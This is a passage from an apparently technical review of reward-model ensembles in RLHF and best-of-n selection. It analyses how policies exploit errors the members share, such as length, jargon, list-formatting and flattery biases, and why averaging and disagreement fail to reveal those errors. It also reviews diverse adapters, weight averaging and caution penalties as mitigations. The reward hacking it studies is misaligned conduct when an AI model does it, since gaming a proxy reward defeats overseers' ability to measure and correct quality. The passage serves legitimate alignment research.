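Averaging can reduce the error variance by a factor of at most 1/ρ, because the variance of the shared error, Var(c) = ρσ², stays in the mean error however many members are added. At ρ = 0.5, doubling an ensemble from five members to ten lowers the error variance from 0.60σ² to 0.55σ². Keeping five members and reducing ρ to 0.4 lowers it to 0.52σ², and five members at ρ = 0.375 have the same error variance as infinitely many at ρ = 0.5. When members are this strongly correlated, a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on making them more different before adding more of them.

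Changing the aggregation rule doesn't remove the limit. Taking the minimum of five members leaves the variance of the shared error, Var(c), unchanged. It also adds about 0.45τ² of private variance, compared with 0.2τ² for the mean, so the total variance at ρ = 0.5 is about 0.72σ².

### What search does with the remaining error

Variance describes a typical response, but best-of-n looks for an unusual one. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound the error of the response that selection returns. Write zᵢ for the ensemble's error on candidate i, with mean zero and variance v, and suppose first that the errors are normal. For any θ > 0, the average of e^(θz) is then e^(θ²v/2). The largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum, so

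E[e^(θ · max zᵢ)] ≤ n · e^(θ²v/2)

The exponential curves upward, so e^(θ · E[max zᵢ]) is no larger than the left side. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives

E[max zᵢ] ≤ (log n)/θ + θv/2

The right side is smallest at θ = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so the same bound holds for its expected error. The bound doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent of each other or of the true rewards.

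Here are the values for σ = 1 and a thousand candidates. The last two columns give the actual averages in the case Gao and colleagues worked out, where the true rewards are also normal with standard deviation 1 and independent of the errors.

| Ensemble | v | Bound on the error | Average error | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 3.72 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 2.56 |
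| Infinitely many, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.63 | 1.32 | 2.65 |
| Five independent members | 0.2 | 1.66 | 0.59 | 2.96 |

Five independent members beat an unlimited supply of correlated ones by a wide margin. Selecting on the true reward itself would give 3.24.

The bound also shows how many more candidates can be searched with an ensemble. Since v = σ²/K_eff, an ensemble has the same bound at n^K_eff candidates as a single model has at n. Five members at ρ = 0.5 have the same bound at 100,000 candidates as one model has at 1,000. Infinitely many members at the same ρ would raise the 100,000 only to a million, while five independent members would raise it to 10¹⁵.

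A companion result limits the loss in quality. The chosen response has the highest combined score, so its true reward can fall short of the best candidate's by at most the difference between their errors. That difference averages no more than 2√(2v log n). For infinitely many members at ρ = 0.5, this bound is 5.26, which is not very informative because a response picked at random would lose only 3.24 on average. The actual loss in the table is about 0.6. Afrin and Shihab found the bounds similarly loose in simulations with normal errors, up to eight members and up to 32 candidates. Across 120 settings, the average error of the chosen response never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds are better for comparing ensembles than for predicting how much quality an application will lose.

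They also assume that the errors keep the same distribution during the search. The proof still works when later candidates depend on earlier scores, as long as the next error, given everything seen so far, still averages zero and is no more widely spread. PPO is likely to break that condition, because as the policy learns to produce responses that all members overrate, the average of c over its responses rises above zero. No bound based on the starting policy's responses limits how far it rises.

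### Errors with heavy tails

The proof used normality only to bound the average of e^(θz). Errors are called sub-Gaussian if they satisfy E[e^(θz)] ≤ e^(θ²v/2) for every θ, where the constant v can be much larger than the variance. Sub-Gaussian errors exceed t with probability at most e^(−t²/(2v)), so extreme errors must be about as rare as under a normal distribution.

A rare exploit can violate this badly. Suppose one response in a thousand has an error of 10 and the others have almost none. The variance is only 0.1, so the formula gives 1.18 for a thousand candidates. But there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate contains the exploit, so the largest error averages 6.3. This is why Afrin and Shihab warn that covariances alone do not justify the bound.

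Suppose one of five reward models overrates a response by 10 points and the other four score it accurately. Averaging the scores leaves 2 points of the error, while taking the minimum removes all of it. The case for pessimism over averaging is strongest when errors are rare, large and confined to one member. If all five models overrate the response by 10 points, no rule for combining their scores removes any of the error.

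Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when tails are heavier still. They call an error X heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0, so that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose X is independent of the true reward V, and V has much lighter tails. Under some technical conditions they prove that

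E[V | X + V ≥ s] → E[V] as s → ∞

Selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives responses no better than average, because a very high score almost always comes from one huge error. When the error's tail is light enough and the true reward V has no upper limit, its expected value instead grows without limit.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem in the heavy-tailed case. A policy can put a probability of about M/s on responses with rewards above s, which adds roughly M to the average reward. For suitable large values of s, the KL divergence is close to zero because such responses are not very rare under the starting policy. A policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy and being no better than it.

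Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and mostly found none. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed, although the rewards for random text were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring text raised the reward from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24. That text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

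This is only mildly reassuring, because samples of this size can't show what happens once in a million responses, and the tests measured single models' rewards, not the errors that several models share. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice. If the shared error is largest for padded or evasive answers, the true reward can fall as the score rises, even when every tail is light.

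### The limit of a larger ensemble

Monteiro Paes and colleagues study ensembles that average their members' rewards. They treat the members as independent draws from a distribution of reward models, such as all those that one training recipe could produce. Let r̄ be the average reward over that distribution, which is r + c in the notation above. They prove that if all rewards are bounded and training reaches the exact optimum under a KL penalty of strength β, the true reward earned with K members approaches the true reward earned by optimizing r̄ as K grows. The expected gap shrinks as 1/√K.

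The proof has two steps. Take two reward functions f and g, and the best policy for each. The true rewards of these policies differ by at most

C · SD(r) · ‖f − g‖

where SD(r) is the standard deviation of the true reward and ‖f − g‖ is the root-mean-square difference between f and g, both over the starting policy's responses. Next, let f be the mean of K members and g be r̄. The members' departures from r̄ are independent and average zero, so ‖f − g‖ shrinks as 1/√K. (The paper's appendix writes this out for an unbiased r̄, but the same steps work for a biased one.)

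Unless the shared error is zero, the ensemble therefore converges on a policy biased by that error. This policy multiplies the ideal policy's probability for each response by e^(c/β), where c is the shared error on that response, and rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.1, a shared error of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds relative to an error-free response by about 148.

The theorem is much less informative about how many members are enough, because the constant C can be as large as e^(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, this is 7.4 at β = 1 and about five billion at β = 0.1.

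The result covers only the mean, but a similar limit holds for the lower-confidence-bound objective, m − ks. As the number of members grows, this objective approaches r + c − kτ(y), where τ(y) is the standard deviation of the private errors for response y. Adding members therefore gives a more precise estimate of this function, but the function still includes the shared error c.

Which errors the members share depends on what the developer varies between them. If the members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, errors from every other part of training stay in the shared error c. Using a different pretraining seed for each member makes some of those errors specific to individual members, so they average out. The rest stay in c until the developer varies their causes too.

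### Where shared errors come from

One cause of shared errors is a common pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrated the responses that the others had chosen. Christian and colleagues traced one such bias to the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, which already differed over achievement and relationships in the same way as the reward models built on them. In all 21 pairings of the two families' chat models, word probabilities leaned toward "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

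Preference training doesn't reliably erase the leanings that reward models inherit from their pretrained models. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models even after another team had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved part of the original network. Ensemble members built on the same pretrained model all start with the same leanings.

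Reward models may also favor their own base model's writing. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, compares how reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and remained after the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

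Shared preference data are a second cause of shared errors, and changing the pretrained model doesn't remove it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same preference data. The models were built on Gemma and Llama and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers with more of one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for both jargon and vagueness.

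The preference data contained some of these leanings. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Structure is the weaker example of an error, because people in the new test mostly agreed with the reward models about it. The published rates are averages over the four models, so they show a common direction but not how often the models err on the same answer. The study had no comparison group of models trained on other data, so it can't establish how much of the bias the data caused.

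Optimization can turn a slight bias into a strong preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% win rate for jargon corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. If every member learned exactly that gap, the best policy at β = 0.1 would have nearly six times the starting policy's odds of giving an answer with jargon rather than an equally good one without it. The 65.5% win rate for structure would multiply the odds by about 600.

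A bias toward longer answers is probably the most widespread bias of this kind. According to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, longer answers are overrepresented among the preferred responses in preference datasets. The paper also lists reward models' biases toward agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

A third cause appears when the policy moves beyond the data. Suppose the true reward rises with answer length up to 200 words and then stays flat, and the preference data contain no longer answers. Five members might each learn a straight line that adds about 0.010 points per word, with a standard deviation between members of 0.001. At 200 words, their average score is 2.0, which is correct, and the standard deviation is 0.2. At 1,000 words, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.0, but the true reward is still 2.0.

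Disagreement has grown fivefold, but the shared error has grown from 0 to 8, so a lower-confidence-bound objective would prefer the shorter answer only with k above 10. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that something similar explains the hacks their ensembles missed, such as the doubled length of summaries. They argue that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that optimization pushes the policy to regions where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

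Research on other neural networks supports this account. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) compared ensembles with two other methods of estimating uncertainty as inputs moved away from the training data. All three understated the error when the inputs were far enough away. One reason may be that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes about networks that replace engineering simulations. An ensemble can flag an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to respond to it differently.

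*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at matching stated uncertainty to actual error, although their lead on calibration seems to narrow once the individual members are well calibrated. However, a policy trained against an ensemble seeks out responses that every member scores highly, and the benchmarks don't select their inputs this way. Good benchmark results are therefore least informative about the responses the policy finds.

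## How correlated are the errors in practice, and can the ensemble reveal it?

The benefit of adding members to an ensemble depends on ρ, the average correlation between their errors. Calculating an error requires the true reward, which nobody has for open-ended answers, so researchers substitute another reward model or a set of human labels. Most measurements also come from language models prompted to judge answers or answer exam questions. These results suggest what to expect from trained reward models, but the numbers don't apply to them directly.

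### Trained reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of five public reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They used a sixth reward model, built on Llama, in place of the true reward and kept it out of every ensemble. Two small language models generated the responses.

An ensemble of four models, two of them DeBERTa, had an effective size of 1.56 (ρ = 0.52) on one language model's responses and 1.49 (ρ = 0.56) on the other's. Pairs of DeBERTa models were more correlated, with effective sizes of 1.09 to 1.16 (ρ of about 0.83 to 0.72).

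The ensemble still helped. With 32 candidates and one DeBERTa model, the winning score overstated quality by 1.19 for one language model and 1.27 for the other. The ensemble of four reduced these errors to 0.80 and 0.69. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. All these figures depend on the Llama model's judgment, and the effective sizes have no error bars.

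In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested on summaries whether ensemble members disagree more where they are wrong. The members were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. They differed in the starting values of their final layer and in their training data, since each ignored a random half of the comparisons and counted the rest twice. To have known right answers, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full set of human comparisons and used it to label the ensemble's training data. They compared the variance of the members' predictions with the ensemble's error relative to the oracle.

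The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. Selecting the 4,096 comparisons with the most disagreement for people to label gave no better accuracy than selecting them at random. Afrin and Shihab later trained a policy on the prompts with the most disagreement. The average gain over three training runs was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result doesn't show whether this helps.

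Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model caused the correlated errors, but they also suggested that ensembles of thousands of models might estimate uncertainty well enough. Adding members probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because disagreement between members doesn't measure the error they share. *RewardUQ* (2026), a later comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, found that model size and initialization affected performance most.

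### Prompted judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine prompted judges from seven model families. A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to evaluate answers, without being trained as a reward model. In three of the four tasks, the judges decided how two pieces of text relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses. Each task had 1,000 items.

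| Task | Effective votes | Average correlation | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 0.39 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 0.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 0.33 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 0.44 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. Comparing the panel with the best judge slightly favors that judge, since identifying it requires the correct labels.

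Choosing judges from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs were all judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

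Some of this correlation comes from disputed items, where a judge can disagree with the majority without being clearly wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Judges can also share errors with the model they evaluate. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured the similarity of two models as

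(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. If reward models behave the same way, an ensemble built on the policy's own model family is a poor choice for finding that policy's mistakes.

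Kohli's correlations are between judges' right or wrong verdicts, while Afrin and Shihab's are between the sizes of reward models' scoring errors. Two reward models can rank a pair of responses correctly and still overrate both, so an effective size near two for judges doesn't confirm the 1.5 for reward models.

### Models that answer questions

The largest samples come from models answering multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

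Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models, comparing only those from different developers, and found the same trend with accuracy. Building reward models on better language models may therefore make their errors more alike, though neither team tested reward models.

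### How often every member fails together

Even an exact value of the pairwise correlation ρ doesn't determine how often every member overrates the same response. This matters for pessimism because the minimum is a lower bound on the true reward except in those cases.

Two ensembles of three members can have the same pairwise error correlations but differ in how often their minimum score is too high. In the first ensemble, all three members overrate one quarter of the responses, and each member alone overrates a different quarter. In the second, each pair of members overrates a different quarter that the third member does not, and no member overrates the remaining quarter. In both ensembles, each member overrates half the responses and each pair jointly overrates a quarter, so every correlation is zero and the effective size is three. However, the minimum is too high on a quarter of the responses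 in the first ensemble and on none in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes this point for models that answer questions and shows that it matters in practice. In one test, all 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted that all would fail only 2.1% of problems, and using a separate correlation for each pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

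Chen explains the excess with a kind of question that every model gets wrong. Suppose all five members of an ensemble overrate the same 5% of responses, and each independently overrates 20% of the rest. The correlation is only 0.17 and the effective size is 3, yet all five members overrate just over 5% of responses. If their errors were independent, with the same individual rates, all five would overrate only 0.08%. Adding members can't bring the share of responses that every member overrates below 5%.

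How often all the models failed together also depended on the question format. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, every model was wrong on essentially none. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. Multiple-choice tests can hide shared gaps in knowledge because each model has some chance of guessing correctly. Reward models mostly score free-form answers, so the second result is more relevant, although scoring an answer is a different task from producing one.

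### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

All these measurements used correct answers, human labels or an outside model. A short proof by Afrin and Shihab shows that the members' scores alone would not have been enough.

Member j's score is again the sum of the true reward, the shared error and the private error:

rⱼ(y) = r(y) + c(y) + uⱼ(y)

Now pick any function h(y) and define

r′(y) = r(y) + h(y) and c′(y) = c(y) − h(y)

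Adding them up gives r′ + c′ + uⱼ = r + c + uⱼ = rⱼ. Every member therefore gives every response the same score whether the true reward is r or r′, and so would any further members from the same training procedure. The mean, the minimum and the disagreement are also the same, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

In the earlier five-member example, response C received scores from 1.7 to 2.1. These scores fit a true reward of 1.9 with no shared error just as well as a true reward of −0.5 with a shared error of 2.4. Low disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a response is good. Since the shared error h can be any function, the scores are compatible with any response being the best candidate or the worst.

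A developer can rule out some choices of h by assuming, for example, that shared errors are small or that they grow where ensemble members disagree. The developer would need evidence from outside the ensemble to support either assumption. The preference labels used in training are one source, but they only record which responses annotators preferred among those they saw.

Disagreement can still be informative on average. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they all agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, not 9.1%. And these errors occurred without anyone searching for items that would fool all nine judges, as optimization in effect does.

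### What an outside reference adds

A reference is another estimate of quality, such as a held-out reward model or a human rating. Write its score as q₁ = r + η₁, where η₁ is its own error. Measuring a member's error against it gives

rⱼ − q₁ = c + uⱼ − η₁

The reference's error, η₁, adds the same amount to every member's measured error, so it looks like an error the members share. If η₁ is independent of the members' own errors, the measured variance of the ensemble's average error is too large by Var(η₁). Disagreement doesn't change, because η₁ cancels when one member's measured error is subtracted from another's.

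This effect could explain much of the effective size of 1.5. Suppose four reward models have independent errors with variance 1, and the reference's error also has variance 1. Each measured error then has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1, so ρ appears to be 0.5 and the effective size appears to be 1.6, although it is really 4. For a pair, the same calculation gives 1.33, well above the 1.09 to 1.16 measured for the DeBERTa models, and the Llama reference was probably more accurate than the one assumed here. Those pairs therefore probably do share errors, but the true effective size of the ensemble of four may be considerably larger than 1.5.

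The bias can also go the other way. If the reference makes the same mistake as the ensemble, η₁ contains c, and the subtraction removes the error the developer is looking for.

A second reference, q₂ = r + η₂, can remove the noise. Let ē be the ensemble's average error, centered at zero. The average product of the two measured errors is

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē) − E[ēη₁] − E[ēη₂] + E[η₁η₂]

If the references' errors average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with ē, the last three terms vanish, leaving Var(ē). In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one reference whose error had variance 1, and 0.623 with two references.

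Real references may not meet these conditions. Afrin and Shihab used two held-out reward models, built on Llama and Mistral, to score eight responses to each prompt. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both scores were the true reward plus independent noise, the correlation could not be negative except by chance. At least one of the models was therefore a poor substitute for the true reward on open-ended prompts, where developers most need one. The estimated loss from using the ensemble was 4.0 with one reference and 7.3 with the other.

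### The attempt at a certificate

Afrin and Shihab developed the two-reference method into a certificate, an upper limit on the chosen response's error that holds with a stated probability. For two responses to the same prompt, they subtract one response's measured error from the other's, once under each reference. This removes any constant that applies to the whole prompt. Half the average product of the two differences estimates the error variance.

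The certificate has to allow for the limited number of pairs, m. For scores between 0 and 1, it adds

4 · √(log(1/δ) / (2m))

to the variance estimate, where δ is the accepted chance that the resulting limit on the variance is too low. The researchers tried it on math problems, where an exact check of the answer served as one reference and the Llama reward model as the other. With 80 pairs and δ = 0.025, the allowance was 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and number of candidates, the certificate was valid but said no more than the range of the scores already did.

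Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Even then, the certificate would not be useful for 32 candidates with these settings, because the limit on the error includes another term, (2/3) · log(n/δ), to allow for rare large errors among n candidates. This term equals 4.8 for n = 32 and δ = 0.025, but the researchers' assumptions already rule out errors above 2. A sharper inequality in their appendix still gives about 2.9 at a variance of 0.017. A useful certificate would need tighter assumptions about the largest possible error as well as more data.

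### Practical checks

A developer can learn more from a small sample by estimating something simpler, the fraction of ensemble-selected responses that are bad. If people examine 300 randomly chosen responses that every member scored highly and find no bad ones, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This method requires reliable examiners, but no estimate of ρ and no assumption about the distribution of the errors. The result applies only to the policy that produced the responses, so a new sample is needed after further training.

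The developer can't use human labels collected before training to measure the errors the reward models share, because the policy now produces different kinds of responses. The developer needs new labels on current responses, including those on which the reward models mostly agree, which selecting by uncertainty would skip. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating an automated judge against known answers separately for each model it evaluates.

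Human annotators also share errors. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine judges. But the majority view of the same annotators defined the correct answer, so the estimate excludes any mistake that most of them made.

Exact verifiers, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of software tests, don't share a reward model's bias toward length or confidence. A developer can mix tasks with such verifiers into the training prompts and check whether accuracy keeps rising with the proxy reward. The tasks have to suit the policy's ability. When Afrin and Shihab tried a programming benchmark, none of their small model's solutions passed the tests, so the verifier couldn't distinguish between them. Verifiers also measure only part of what people want, so a policy that solves math problems correctly may still have learned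 to pad its advice.

For open-ended answers, checking the ensemble with a reward model from another pretraining run is cheaper than using human raters. If the outside model's scores stop rising while the ensemble's continue to climb, the policy is probably exploiting errors peculiar to the ensemble. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, separately pretrained models detected more of the inflated gain than models with the same pretraining. The outside model should preferably have different preference data as well. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, an open model family, favored Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did. The developer must also keep the outside model out of training and out of the choice between final policies. Otherwise, these steps will favor policies that exploit its errors too.

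Agreement from a second reward model is weaker evidence than disagreement. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran the one-word-answer test described earlier on ten public reward models. The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer. But the researchers also found that the models overvalued common tokens, and a second model with the same bias would not expose it.

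The simplest check is to record basic features of the responses throughout training, such as their length, the share that are lists and the share that express doubt. Such a record would have shown both the doubling of summary length and the spread of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Decreases in length matter as well as increases, since some reward models penalize length. Fein and colleagues found this penalty with a test that is also easy to run before training. For each math problem, they took a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length and a correct one nearly three times as long, then checked whether the reward model preferred each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. They also found a bias related to an answer's position and a bias toward the writing styles of particular language models, both of which are worth testing for.

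A change in one of these features doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting an error, since some questions need longer answers. Having people compare responses of equal length can show whether quality has improved or only length has changed.

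## What reduces or catches the errors that members share?

Every aggregation rule passes the shared error c through in full, so changing the rule doesn't help. A developer can instead make the members more varied, so that only some of them make a mistake that they all made before, or add a penalty that doesn't depend on disagreement. People can also label the policy's new responses, which adds information that the reward models never had.

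### Adapters trained to differ

Pretrain ensembles and mixed model families add variety, but they require several full models. LoRA adapters need far fewer resources, though adapters on the same frozen network tend to be similar. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that this lack of variety was the cause.

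They therefore reward the adapters for being different. Each adapter starts with a thin matrix A, whose r rows determine which directions of a layer's input the adapter can read. The method stacks the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with Nr rows. If the members are identical, the stacked matrix has a rank of at most r, and if all the rows are independent, it has rank Nr. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so training maximizes a smoother quantity:

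(sum of the singular values) / √(sum of their squares)

For example, suppose two members' matrices each have one row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 1.41. The policy then trains on the lower-confidence-bound objective with a KL penalty.

This term measures differences between the members' weights, not between their errors. Two adapters can respond to different directions in the network's activations and still both learn to reward length, because many features of a text vary with its length. The members also share the frozen network and the preference data. The method may therefore keep the members from sharing some errors, but it cannot remove a bias in the labels.

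Zhai and colleagues report that their penalty reduces overoptimization, but a comparison by Zhang, Ton and colleagues was less favorable. Their own method, which needs only one reward model, beat an ensemble of five adapters by 65.5% to 19.0% on dialogue and by 84% to 16% on summaries. For the ensemble, they tried both ordinary adapters and the more varied kind, and reported whichever did better on each dataset. They may still have tuned their own method more carefully.

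### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained network, varying the order of the data, the training settings and each run's starting checkpoint. They then average the models' weights to produce a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than one member.

Averaging the weights of reward models works when they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because their weights stay close enough that the averages are also good reward models. Averaging unrelated networks usually produces a bad model. Weight averaging therefore can't be combined with varying the pretraining across members, which is one of the better ways to reduce the errors they share.

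A simplified two-layer model shows which errors the method reduces. Suppose a fraction p of the training runs learns some feature of the responses. Averaging the scores gives that feature a weight of p. Averaging the weights gives it p², because the feature affects the score only if the first layer extracts it and the second layer uses it, and averaging shrinks both by p. With invented fractions, the two methods compare as follows:

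| Feature | Runs that learn it | Weight after averaging scores | Weight after averaging weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are better | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A useful sign of accuracy | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A memorized labeling mistake | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Weight averaging nearly removes the memorized mistake but leaves the length bias intact. The bias's weight rises from two to four times that of the useful indicator of accuracy.

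Ramé and colleagues liken the surviving features to causes that hold across different environments. The analogy is weak because their runs all use the same comparisons, so a bias in those comparisons can appear as a feature in every run. The journalist Roger Montti quotes the paper's caveat that the method doesn't remove all "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data."

The experiments used Google's PaLM models to summarize Reddit posts. When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the reversed labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. As in the first simulated experiments, random reversals favor a method that removes errors specific to individual members.

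In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on the weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on the best single reward model. Weight averaging delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed it further but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate. The ensemble in these tests had only two members, to save computation, so comparing it with larger weight averages favors weight averaging. The language model that judged the policies had also labeled the training data, so its judgments probably would not have revealed any bias it had passed on to the reward models.

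Weight averaging also hides how much the members disagree, because the averaged model gives each response only one score. The developer can't subtract a penalty for spread without running the separate members as well. Hahami and colleagues describe weight averaging as trading information about the distribution of rewards for robustness.

### Caution as curiosity in reverse

Penalties that don't rely on disagreement need only one reward model. Yu and colleagues give cost as a reason to want this, since organizations typically train only one reward model per domain. Their prediction-error penalty, which they call caution, reverses a technique from reinforcement learning in which an agent gets a bonus for visiting situations it can't yet predict. It works in five steps:

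1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy. They need no labels.
2. Run each response through the frozen reward model and record its features at an intermediate layer, written T(x, y).
3. Train a second, smaller network P to predict those features from the prompt and response.
4. For each new candidate, compute the prediction error α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
5. Select the response with the highest r(x, y) − λα(x, y), after putting both terms on a common scale.

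The second network has only learned to predict features of ordinary responses, so its errors should be larger on unusual ones. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the ensemble agrees, so α can still be high when five reward models all overrate a strange response.

The researchers trained the predictor only on prompts from GSM8K, using responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested it on two harder sets as well. These are the accuracies with 512 candidates per problem:

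| Test | Reward model | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the response with the most predictable features. Adding the score raises accuracy by less than a point on GSM8K and lowers it on the other two sets. On BIG-Bench Hard, selection by the reward model alone had reached 17.3% with fewer candidates before accuracy collapsed. The penalty limited the damage, but a developer would have done better to discard the score, and would not have known this without correct answers to check against.

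Two of the paper's examples suggest that the penalty may work partly by detecting answers that ignore the required format. Among 1,000 answers to a word problem, the reward model ranked first a long, step-by-step solution that gave 50 pounds of laundry instead of 100 and ignored the instruction to put the final number in a fixed format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Ignored formatting is an easy sign of a bad answer on school math problems, but conversations may have no such sign.

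The predictor also has to be imperfect. One that is too good can reproduce even the features of unfamiliar responses, which makes α small where it should be large. Larger networks predicted the features better but reached only 78.4 to 80.2% on GSM8K, while smaller ones reached 81.3 to 82.2%. The choice of features matters as well. When the predictor's target was a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, the best result with 512 candidates was 74.9%.

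### Uncertainty in the last layer

Caution uses a trained network to measure unfamiliarity, while the coverage-based estimate of Zhang, Ton and colleagues uses a formula, U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e). A reward model's score is φᵀe, where e is the list of features in its last internal layer and φ is the weights on those features. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces most of what is in e, but φ comes only from the preference data, which determine it well in some directions and poorly in others.

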